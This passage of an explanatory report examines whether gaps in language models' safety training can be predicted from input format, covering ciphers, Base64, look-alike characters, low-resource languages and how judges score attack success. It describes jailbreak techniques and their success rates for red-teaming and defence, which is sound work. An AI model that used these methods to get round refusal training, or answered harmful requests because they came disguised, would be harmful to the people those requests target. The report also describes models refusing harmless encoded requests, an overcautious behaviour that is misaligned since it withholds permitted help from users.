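# Predicting which future input formats will open gaps in safety training

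## What is a gap in safety training, and what would count as predicting one?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models to the public as assistants and train them to decline certain requests, such as for help with fraud or instructions for building a bomb. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found models that decline a harmful request in plain English text but answer the same request in another form, such as a cipher, a little-used language, an image or a recording. Such a case is a *format gap*. People have mostly found these gaps by trial and error on finished models. The practical question is whether anyone can predict where the gaps will be before a model or a new type of input reaches the public.

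### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a model in stages. In *pretraining*, they train it on text, images and sound. This takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The model gains broad knowledge and many skills that nobody set out to teach it, but no particular tendency to refuse requests. In *post-training*, developers shape how the model behaves. *Safety training* is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. In one common method, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model on the ratings. In another, adversarial training, the developer writes attacks on the model and trains it to refuse them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods and warns that attackers gain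 openings wherever safeguards from training fail to carry over to the settings where people use the model.

A request's content is what the person wants, and its format is the language, encoding, modality (text, image, audio or video) or structure in which it reaches the model. A typed question, its Zulu translation and a photograph of a handwritten copy have the same content in three formats. Ideally, refusal would depend only on content, but safety training doesn't guarantee this. The model learns from examples, and examples of harmful requests resemble one another in wording and form as well as in meaning, so it may learn to refuse based on either.

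*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks and defences, describes models that refuse harmless questions containing an alarming word, such as how to "kill" a process on a computer. A format gap is the opposite error, in which the model answers a harmful request presented in an unfamiliar form.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) contains a workable test for such mistakes. The test compares a model's responses to plain harmful requests and to altered versions of each, and keeps only the cases in which the model refused the plain version but answered the altered one. This left between 830 and 1,330 cases, depending on how readily the model refused to begin with. Because the test excludes requests that the model would have answered anyway, the alteration is the likely cause of the remaining failures. Some alterations changed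 the story around a request, as role play does, but not its format, so the test covers more than format gaps.

### Two explanations of why refusal fails

The usual account of these failures comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two of them.

*Competing objectives* arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a request that makes refusing conflict with one of the other goals, for instance by dictating an agreeable opening for the answer. On GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, dictating such an opening worked for 22% of requests, compared with 6% when the researchers used a neutral greeting instead. The request stays in plain English, so the failure has little to do with format.

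*Mismatched generalization* is the explanation relevant to format gaps. Pretraining uses more data, and more varied data, than safety training does, so the model learns to handle some kinds of input on which it was never taught to refuse. A harmful request written in one of these ways gets a competent answer. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of encoding computer data as letters and digits. They infer that large models learned to read Base64 during pretraining, and that safety training probably included nothing so unnatural.

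Besides codes, they listed many other inputs that safety training had probably missed, including many unrelated requests in a row, unusual output formats such as JSON (a notation that programs use to exchange data), and text in the style of a website that would have been in the model's pretraining data. To test such inputs, they took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing and sorted every response by hand. The table gives the share of requests that got an on-topic answer and the share with an unclear result, where the model misunderstood the request or went off topic.

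| Form of the request | GPT-4: answered | GPT-4: unclear | Claude v1.3: answered | Claude v1.3: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Base64 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Many requests in a row | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Encyclopedia-style article | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Letter-shift cipher | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Look-alike characters | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

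GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, answered 3% of the Base64 requests, and 91% of its responses were unclear. It could not read the encoding, so it had no Base64 ability that safety training could have failed to cover.

The Base64 row combines two changes, a detail that citations of it tend to omit. The researchers encoded the request in Base64 and also had the model reply in Base64. When they encoded only the request, GPT-4 answered three of the 32 requests (9%), compared with one in plain English, and Claude answered none. The best-known format gap of 2023 is therefore small if "format" means only the form of the request.

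### Measuring a gap

Nearly every number in this field is an *attack success rate*. Lin and colleagues give the classic formula, which for a test set of n requests reads:

ASR = [ I(Q₁) + I(Q₂) + … + I(Qₙ) ] / n

Each adversarial request Qᵢ has a score I(Qᵢ), which is 1 if the model's output complies with the request and 0 otherwise. The size of a format gap is the average score in the new format minus the average score for the same requests in plain English.

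All the difficulty sits in I. Somebody, or some program, has to decide what counts as compliance, and this judge can change the result completely. The cheapest judge is keyword matching, which counts a success whenever the response contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases. A stricter kind grades what the response is worth. The best-known grading scheme comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*:

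score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A second language model decides whether the response is a refusal (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The researchers rescale both ratings to a range of 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, as does an answer with no substance. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 responses, keyword matching overstated success by an average of 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the second model's scores overstated it by 0.012.

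An experiment by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, shows how much this matters for formats. They gave three small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 50 harmful requests, both in plain English and translated into four languages with little training text. The rates below combine the results for the three models, so each format has 150 cases.

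| Judge | Plain English | Translated | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 12.7% | 96.0% | +83 points |
| Trained classifier | 1.3% | 62.7% | +61 points |
| Graded harmfulness | 8.0% | 2.7% | −5 points |

The gap changes sign when the graded judge replaces keyword matching. Under the graded judge, translation made these models slightly less useful to an attacker than plain English did, even though each translated request had four chances to succeed and each English request had one. The researchers read the final responses of one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, which keyword matching counts as a success. The models were small and the graded judge had no separate validation in this setting, so the last row does not prove that translation is harmless in general. But whether a forecast of a large gap here would have been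 right depends on the scoring method, which many papers mention only briefly.

Souly and colleagues met the same problem with GPT-4. An earlier team had reported a 43% success rate for harmful requests in Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues re-tested the attack, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. They explain that a model must be both willing and able to give a harmful answer, and that many attacks make it more willing but less able. To isolate the effect on ability, they ran 37 attack methods on Dolphin, a model without safety training that would answer harmful requests anyway. The methods that most reduced refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. Strange formats may well have both effects, since a model may fail to recognise a request as harmful for the same reason that it fails to understand it properly.

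Judges also err at different rates on different material. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected measurement as

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. One system still measures 0.46 and the other 0.60, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each. The formula has an awkward consequence for format gaps. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer in either format, so that α is zero in both. The measured gap is then the false positive rate in the new format minus the rate in English, and a judge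 that garbled output confuses will report a gap where none exists.

Better judges reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six common judges on the same human-labelled answers from two datasets. On one dataset, the best judge counted 5.8% of failed jailbreaks as successes. On the harder dataset, which leaves out plain refusals, only 64.7% of the successes reported by the weakest judge were real. Both datasets are entirely in English, the one language in which translation cannot open a format gap. *SoK* (2025) reports that one widely used judge's verdicts on identical saved answers shifted by 71 to 87 percentage points, depending on whether testers showed it the original request or the disguised one.

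The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when p is 1%, 90 attempts raise the chance to about 60%. They also took 50 unaltered English requests that Llama 2 had refused on a single try and sampled 100 answers to each. As scored by the graded judge, half of the requests got at least one harmful answer. A comparison that allows many tries in a new format but only one in English therefore measures the effect of repeated tries as well as the effect of the format.

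### What a forecast has to state

To predict a format gap, a forecaster has to name the format, the model or class of models, and the expected size of the gap, and record the forecast, with a date, before anyone knows the outcome. The forecast also has to fix the requests, the number of attempts and the judge, because the measured size depends on them. With these details, the forecast can turn out false, and people who disagree about it can agree on how to test it. For example, a forecaster might predict that when a given company first releases a model that accepts speech, spoken versions of 200 specified requests will succeed at least 15 percentage points more often than typed versions, with one attempt each and a specified graded judge.

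Remarks in the literature seldom meet this standard. In 2023, Wei and colleagues noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in a letter-shift cipher, and that GPT-5 might. They named a format and a model but gave no size or date, and "might" is compatible with either result. Their remark also concerns reading the cipher, which is different from failing to refuse.

A forecast can also be too vague to be useful. For each of the 32 requests in the same study, at least one of 28 attacks got an answer from GPT-4, and the same was true of Claude v1.3. A prediction in 2023 that some attack would work was therefore bound to be right. It is more useful to predict which formats safety training will fail on and by how much. Predicting which formats it will hold on is just as useful, because a developer with limited time for testing needs to know what to leave out.

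The easiest forecast of this kind is to rank known formats on a new model, because the forecaster has results for the same formats on earlier models and needs only to judge how the new one differs. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) addresses a similar task, estimating a model's attack success rate from the rates of models that behave like it. However, it predicts only one overall rate for each model, and a model with a low overall rate can still fail badly on one format.

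The effect of a known format is harder to forecast once developers add a new modality. Testers may know how a model handles a rare language in writing and how it handles spoken English, but have no result for the rare language in speech. The forecaster has to assume that the two effects add up, that the larger one dominates, or that the model understands so little that neither effect appears.

The hardest kind of prediction is naming a format that nobody has tried. The forecaster has no earlier rate to start from and must think of the candidate before estimating anything. Wei and colleagues made a serious attempt at this with their list of uncovered inputs, and they used their two explanations to design new attacks, several of which worked. But they published the ideas together with the results, so readers cannot tell how many equally plausible ideas the same reasoning would have produced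 that failed.

### Why "safety training did not cover it" is not yet a forecast

Mismatched generalization is the idea that models fail on inputs their safety training did not cover, so using it to predict gaps requires knowing what the training covered. Outsiders do not know this because OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish their safety-training data, and Wei and colleagues say they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. In practice, people infer coverage from behaviour. They conclude that training missed a format if it breaks refusal, and that training covered it, or something close enough, if it does not. Used this way, the explanation fits every result, so it cannot predict which formats will open gaps.

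Their list of formats that safety training had probably missed includes both many requests in a row and encyclopedia-style articles. Claude v1.3 answered 47% of harmful requests in the first format and none in the second. Perhaps Anthropic's training had covered only the second, but the only evidence for that is the difference in results it is supposed to explain.

Independent evidence about a model's training can help predict whether a format will open a gap. Anthropic's own publications gave reason to think that it had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, so somebody could have predicted that a role-play attack would fail on Claude. One such attack worked on three quarters of the requests to GPT-4 and none of those to Claude. Coverage can be crude, though. Claude also refused a harmless request in the role-play wrapping, apparently because it had learned to refuse the wrapping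 regardless of the request inside.

Coverage also changes over time. Long lists of requests were an unexplored input in 2023, but by 2025 the training data in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* included harmful requests hidden in long lists of harmless ones. A table of gaps therefore goes out of date as developers read the papers that report them. More safety training does not necessarily help with formats, either. *UniGuard* (2026), a paper on a small model that screens for unsafe material, reports that adding written safety policies to the training data raised the model's score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test from the same domain but barely changed it on two others. The paper reports better results from showing the model the same case in several forms.

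Turning the explanation into a forecast requires measuring coverage before seeing which formats fail. A developer could count the safety-training examples in each format, but would also need to know how far refusal spreads from those formats to similar ones. Outsiders have to estimate coverage from how well a model reads a format, how much text exists in it, or how far the model's internal state for a request in that format is from its state for the same request in English. The model's ability to read a format is the easiest of these to test, and the ciphers of 2023 were an early test of it.

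## Does the ability to read an encoding predict failure?

A model cannot answer a request that it cannot read, so a reading test should at least rule out some formats. A developer can run the test without harmful content by encoding ordinary sentences, asking the model to decode them and counting how many it gets right. A pass is harder to interpret, because the skill that lets a model answer an encoded request also lets it detect that the request is harmful.

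### Three probabilities

An encoded request succeeds only if the model understands it, does not refuse, and gives a useful answer. The chance of success is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(understands) × P(does not refuse, given that it understands) × P(useful answer, given both)

This formula fits Souly and colleagues' point that a model must be both willing and able, and it splits ability into reading the request and answering it well. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements.

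| Model | Understands | Does not refuse | Useful answer | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| Middling | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.336 |
| Strong, with refusal that covers the format | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.045 |

The weak and the strong model have the same success rate for opposite reasons. The weak one rarely decodes the request, whereas the strong one decodes nearly everything and refuses. As capability increases between them, risk first rises, mostly because models read the encoding better, and then falls, entirely because they refuse more often. If the strong model refused no more often than the middling one, its success rate would be 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.95, or 54%. Greater capability therefore lowers the risk only if refusal extends to the new format.

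The formula also implies that a model that understands 5% of the requests in some format can give harmful answers to at most 5% of them, however poor its safety training. It sets no minimum, so a model that understands 95% of the requests might answer nearly all of them or none.

### Refusal without understanding

The product describes only successful attempts. In a failed attempt, the model may have understood the request and refused it, misread it, or refused text it never understood.

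In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this last kind by giving four small open-weight models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on matching themes, first in plain English and then in look-alike letters from another alphabet. Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones in plain English, and 99% of both in look-alike letters. Much of the increase came from a sentence announcing an encoding, which accompanied the encoded requests. When the researchers put that sentence in front of ordinary English, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests. Another model, Mistral 7B, could not read a second format and refused every request in it, harmful or not.

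The judge also counted responses as refusals when they only repeated the request or strayed from it, even though the model had not recognised harm. Two annotators checked a sample of these supposed refusals, and one put 63% of them in that group while the other put 49%.

A model's overall refusal rate mixes two quite different rates:

R = U × r₁ + (1 − U) × r₀

U is the share of requests that the model understands, r₁ is its refusal rate on those, and r₀ is its refusal rate on the rest. Suppose the weak model in the table refuses 90% of the requests it doesn't understand. Its overall refusal rate is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, which looks like good safety training. But it refuses only 10% of the harmful requests it understands, so most of the protection may disappear when a later version learns to read the format. Testing harmless requests in the same format is an easy way to detect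 this problem, since a model that refuses them just as often is not responding to harm.

### Being able to read, and reading

A model may pass a decoding test but fail to decode the same input when asked to answer it, which is what an attacker usually wants. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) measured decoding and answering separately in ten open-weight models, using harmful requests in Arabic typed in Latin letters, Hindi in a Latin transliteration, and English with digits in place of some letters. To test understanding, Bin Safi had each model choose a request's meaning from four similar options and read the choice from the model's output probabilities, so the model could not refuse.

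Qwen3 4B chose correctly in 78.5% of trials with the Latin-letter Arabic. When given the requests directly, it refused 5% of them in this format, compared with 94% in Arabic script. Harmful answers did not replace the missing refusals, so a refusal count alone would overstate the safety gap. Averaged over the ten models, 64% of responses to the Latin-letter Arabic were off topic, 25% were refusals and 5% were on topic. In each of the three rewritten formats, at most 4.5% of any model's responses contained specific, usable harmful content.

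Using Qwen's 78.5% as the "understands" term in the formula would have badly overstated the danger. That term should be the share of requests that the model understands while it is responding normally. A better stand-in is how often the model gives a relevant response to harmless requests in the format. Across Bin Safi's ten models, this rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the refusal rate on harmful requests in Latin-letter Arabic (1 would be a perfect correlation). Models that read the format better tended to refuse more, though this result covers only ten models and one format.

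Bin Safi also asked five of the models to rewrite each request in its usual script, then sent each model its own rewriting as the request. Refusal rates rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and format. Gemma 3 4B's rate on the transliterated Hindi rose from 34% to 86%. A strong model that works out the plain text before answering may therefore refuse as it ordinarily would, without any training on the format.

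Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the ten models, refused the most Latin-letter Arabic requests (74%) but also gave the most on-topic answers (14%). It answered about one in six of the requests it engaged with, although it had refused 97% when the requests were in Arabic script. Not all of those answers were harmful (4% of its responses contained specific harmful content). Still, better reading had increased both refusals and answers, as the product implies when refusal covers a format only partly.

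### The cipher record

The earliest reports fit well with the idea that a model's ability to read an encoding sets a ceiling on its failures. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023) introduced CipherChat, a method of conversing with models in cipher. GPT-4 was the only model in its comparison that could converse in a letter-shift cipher. Of the other models, only Claude 2 could converse in numeric character codes. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) report in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* that 73.4% of GPT-4's responses in the letter-shift cipher were unsafe. They also cite an average success rate of 52% across five models for ArtPrompt, a 2024 attack that draws words as pictures made of typed characters.

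The GPT-4 figure seems inconsistent with Wei and colleagues' result from the same year, in which most of GPT-4's responses to a letter-shift cipher were unclear. CipherChat gave the model instructions and examples, which probably explains much of the difference. A model's ability to read an encoding therefore depends partly on how much help the attacker supplies, and a test without that help can underestimate that ability.

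Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, tested invented ciphers and then layers of two ciphers, which raised success on GPT-4o from 40% to 78%. They also measured decoding next to attack success for nine encodings, which makes their results a direct test of the predictor. GPT-4o decoded every Base64 request but answered only 10% of them, while it decoded 42% of the requests in one invented format and answered 36%. Across the nine encodings, the published rates give a correlation between decoding and success of about 0.9 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.7 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 0.3 for GPT-4o. (Llama 3.1 8B could decode only one of the nine well, so its correlation means little.)

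With nine encodings per model, the estimates are rough, but the pattern is what we would expect from the product. Llama 70B and Gemini could reliably read only three of the nine formats, so much of the outcome depended on whether they could read the input. GPT-4o could read most of them, so the remaining differences had to come largely from refusal. Decoding scores may therefore become less informative as models improve. Handa and colleagues suggest that developers had added the common encodings to safety training, but they too infer this mainly from the low success rate of attacks using them.

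Attacks sometimes succeeded more often than the model decoded the requests. In one format, GPT-4o decoded 6% of requests and answered 16%. Handa and colleagues found that models could infer a request's meaning from a partly decoded sentence, so a strict decoding score can underestimate how much a model understands. Encoding can also make an attack less successful. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 66% of the requests in the plain-English version of the attack, and to a smaller share in seven of the nine encodings.

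Gibbs and colleagues sent disguised requests to eight models, some of which required a reply in a letter-shift cipher. To separate understanding from refusal, they labelled each response by hand for whether the model had understood the request and whether the attack had worked. The table gives success rates.

| Attack | All attempts | Understood attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| One message, plain reply | 21.7% | 22.9% |
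| One message, ciphered reply | 20.2% | 38.6% |
| Several messages, plain reply | 24.5% | 26.7% |
| Several messages, ciphered reply | 23.7% | 54.1% |

Demanding a ciphered reply made no difference to the success rate over all attempts, but nearly doubled it among the attempts that the models understood. If almost every success came from an understood request, these rates imply that the models understood about half of the attacks that demanded a ciphered reply and more than nine in ten of the others. The cipher made the models less likely to refuse but also less likely to understand the request, and the two effects cancelled out. The cipher therefore looks harmless in the first column, but it would make attacks more successful against a model that could handle it.

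The sample was small, with 382 labelled cases and one run of each. The labelling rules also counted every refused request as understood, but Zhang and colleagues' results undermine that assumption. If some requests were refused without being understood, the true success rate among understood requests was even higher.

Difficulty matters in the same way when the model stays fixed and the cipher changes. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) found that, in most of the model families they tested, jailbreaks succeeded most often at intermediate difficulty, and the most effective difficulty was higher for more capable models.

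A cipher that is simple for people can be hard for a model. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, tested five models on nine ciphers and scored decoding from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99 on a letter-shift cipher, but no model scored above 0.07 on Bacon's cipher, a simple seventeenth-century code. They attribute the low scores to the cipher's rarity in pretraining data and to its length, since it turns a text into about eight times as many tokens (the chunks in which a model processes text). GPT-4o, when given the key, decoded 98% of requests in one of the formats Handa and colleagues invented. Maskey and colleagues' conclusion that models decode only ciphers they encountered in pretraining is therefore too broad, though it may hold when no key is given.

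Maskey and colleagues also show why a reading test should use harmless text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 99% of harmless texts written in a letter-shift cipher exactly, but only 64% of harmful instructions in the same cipher. The researchers attribute the drop to safety training, so a decoding score on harmful text partly measures refusal.

### What happens as models get stronger

The cipher studies of 2023 and 2024 compared models from different companies, with different safety training, so capability was only one of many differences between them. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to five of that company's own Claude models. Nineteen of the jailbreaks use ciphers, and the other nine use methods such as role play and injected instructions. Most of the 28 came from experienced testers who had attacked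 working safeguards, not from academic papers.

The questions themselves were harmless. Zhu and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks of biology and general science, put them through each jailbreak, and measured how much accuracy fell:

relative loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

An attacker would look for the wording that gets the best answers, so the score for each jailbreak and benchmark is the highest from ten ways of asking. The table shows accuracy without and with jailbreaks on two of the five benchmarks, GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions that need reasoning) and WMDP Bio (mostly recall of biology). The last column is the average relative loss in accuracy over all five.

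| Model | GPQA Diamond | WMDP Bio | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6 → 39.1 | 82.2 → 55.1 | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2 → 51.4 | 85.5 → 73.8 | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9 → 70.9 | 88.7 → 83.5 | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4 → 87.3 | 89.9 → 87.8 | 8% |

With jailbreaks applied, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length before answering. Most of the Opus 4.6 loss came from a DNA cloning benchmark, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The average loss on the other four benchmarks was about 3.5%. At that reasoning length, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five.

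Decoding ability explains a good part of the trend. Zhu and colleagues audited GPQA transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and found that decoding success correlated with task precision at r = 0.793. Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The performance loss from complex ciphers shrank gradually with each stronger model, while the loss from jailbreaks without ciphers fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed low. A few ciphers remained hard for every model.

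Jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to reduce performance more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The strangeness of the text, measured by how poorly a language model could predict it, had no significant correlation with the loss in performance. These results agree with Maskey and colleagues' explanation for Bacon's cipher. Length is also useful for forecasting, because forecasters can count the tokens in an encoded text before testing whether a model can read it.

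The loss in performance also depended on the task, averaging 21.8% across the models on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. A jailbreak that leaves a model able to recall facts may therefore still impair its reasoning. In a preliminary test on longer, multi-step biology tasks, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% on average across nine jailbreaks. The researchers nonetheless advise developers not to assume that a jailbreak will make a strong model much less useful.

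Of the three probabilities, the study shows that understanding and usefulness rise together with capability, but it does not measure refusal. A model has no good reason to refuse a harmless biology question, so the accuracy scores mainly reflect whether it understood the disguised question and could still answer it well. Models do sometimes refuse harmless text because it looks encoded, and any such refusals would have counted as wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues also studied only Claude models and assume that the losses would be similar on harmful questions.

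### What a reading test can forecast

A model's ability to read a format predicts when that format becomes usable. GPT-4 usually failed to follow Wei and colleagues' letter-shift cipher in 2023, but a year later GPT-4o decoded 98% of requests in such a cipher in Handa and colleagues' tests. Someone who had tracked decoding scores on harmless text could have seen the change and told testers to add the format. They could not have predicted the size of the gap from those scores, because GPT-4o answered 24% of the requests in the letter-shift cipher but 40% in another encoding that it read slightly less well.

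A developer can use a model's ability to read a format to decide whether to test that format. If a new model cannot respond sensibly to harmless requests in the format, even with as much help as an attacker could give, harmful requests will probably fail too, and testing can wait for the next model. Once a model begins to respond sensibly, the developer needs to test whether it refuses harmful requests in that format and still answers harmless ones. Formats that a slightly weaker model partly understands need the closest watch, because a modest improvement in reading could quickly make attacks more successful.

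A model's ability to read an encoding does not predict whether it will refuse harmful requests written in it. Among the models Bin Safi tested, the better readers refused more. But of the four models Handa and colleagues tested, only GPT-4o could read layered ciphers, and it gave harmful answers to most of them. The difference is how far refusal extends, and for written languages the obvious proxy for that is the amount of training text available.

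## Does scarce training data predict which languages fail?

Languages are the best test of whether scarce data predicts format gaps. Nobody outside a company knows how much Base64 was in its model's pretraining data, but anyone can estimate how much text exists in Zulu or Polish, rank the languages, and compare the ranking with the failures. If scarcity predicted the failures, a developer could identify likely gaps with very little effort before training a model.

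### Two kinds of scarcity

The usual measure of how much training data a language has is its share of the web. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) uses shares from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because developers seldom publish what their pretraining data contains. It classes languages as high-resource if they make up more than 1% of the archive (such as German, Russian and Chinese), medium-resource between 0.1% and 1% (Korean, Greek and Hindi), and low-resource below 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba).

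Other researchers publish classes without a numerical cut-off, and the classes don't always match. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a benchmark of 18 languages, uses four tiers. It puts Russian and Japanese in the same tier as Arabic and Korean, whereas Aziz and colleagues rank Russian and Japanese higher. It also puts Hindi and Swahili together, although they fall into different classes by web share. Anyone forecasting that low-resource languages will fail therefore has to say whose list they are using.

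Both lists rank languages by general text, which mostly matters for pretraining. Safety training instead uses harmful requests paired with refusals. A language may have plenty of web text but no refusal examples, or hardly any web text but thousands of refusals that a developer deliberately produced. In the previous section's three-probability account, pretraining text mainly affects whether a model understands a request and answers it well, while safety data mainly affects whether it refuses. Scarce pretraining text should therefore make attacks less successful, and scarce safety data should make them more successful. A language's share of web text is a reasonable proxy for its safety data only if developers write their refusals in the languages that are common on the web, which outsiders usually cannot check.

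### The first results

The idea that safety training is weaker in languages with little training data dates from two papers of late 2023. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English requests into 12 languages and GPT-4's answers back into English. GPT-4 answered under 1% of the requests in English, but 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guaraní.

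Their best-known figure, 79%, counts a request as answered if it worked in any of those four languages. If the four attempts were independent and each succeeded at its language's own rate, at least one would work for 84% of requests, so much of the 79% comes from having four tries. The rates for individual languages also differ threefold, though training data is scarce for all four. About two thirds of the responses in Hmong and Guaraní were unclear, which suggests that GPT-4 often failed to understand these languages. Souly and colleagues' re-test in Scots Gaelic suggests that even the successes may overstate the harm.

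*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, by Deng, Zhang and colleagues, introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in English and nine other languages, and used it to test ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models gave unsafe output about three times as often in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) as in the high-resource ones (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese).

MultiJail contains translation errors that matter when comparing languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to check its 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. About 11% had notable problems or worse. One turned a request about hot-wiring a car into a request about warming it up. Translation quality correlated only weakly with safety, so such errors probably don't explain the threefold difference, but they can easily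 distort the result for a single request.

### Eight open models

In October 2026, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag published a much broader comparison, *How I Aligned Your Model*. They wanted harmful requests in dozens of languages, both to test models and to train them, but a well-trained model tends to refuse even to translate such requests. They therefore had a model remove the harmful words, translate the harmless frame that remained, and fill the gaps in the target language. Filling the same gaps with harmless words produced a matching harmless request. Other models checked each step. Experts who spoke the languages agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels in a sample, but only 65% of the "harmless" ones.

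They expanded 200 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, into about 174,000 variants in 60 languages and gave them all to eight open-weight models. A judge model counted unsafe answers. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for English and for 14 other languages that Aziz and colleagues also classify.

| Web share | Language | Apertus v1.5 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama 3.3 70B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Qwen3.5 27B | Apertus 70B | Apertus 8B | Gemma 4 31B |
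|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | English | 0.3 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| High | German | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| High | French | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| High | Dutch | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| High | Polish | 0.9 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 12.5 | 0.4 | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.7 |
| High | Russian | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 8.9 | 3.4 |
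| High | Chinese | 0.1 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Medium | Arabic | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 13.9 | 0.2 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| Medium | Korean | 0.4 | 0.1 | 11.0 | 15.4 | 0.1 | 16.0 | 17.3 | 5.3 |
| Medium | Thai | 1.1 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 12.2 | 0.5 | 13.1 | 11.1 | 2.6 |
| Medium | Greek | 0.8 | 0.3 | 10.2 | 24.4 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| Medium | Hindi | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 18.5 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
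| Medium | Persian | 1.6 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 14.8 | 0.6 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 3.1 |
| Low | Amharic | 3.7 | 2.3 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Low | Yoruba | 15.5 | 1.5 | 16.0 | 16.8 | 0.7 | 10.9 | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| | **Rank correlation** | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

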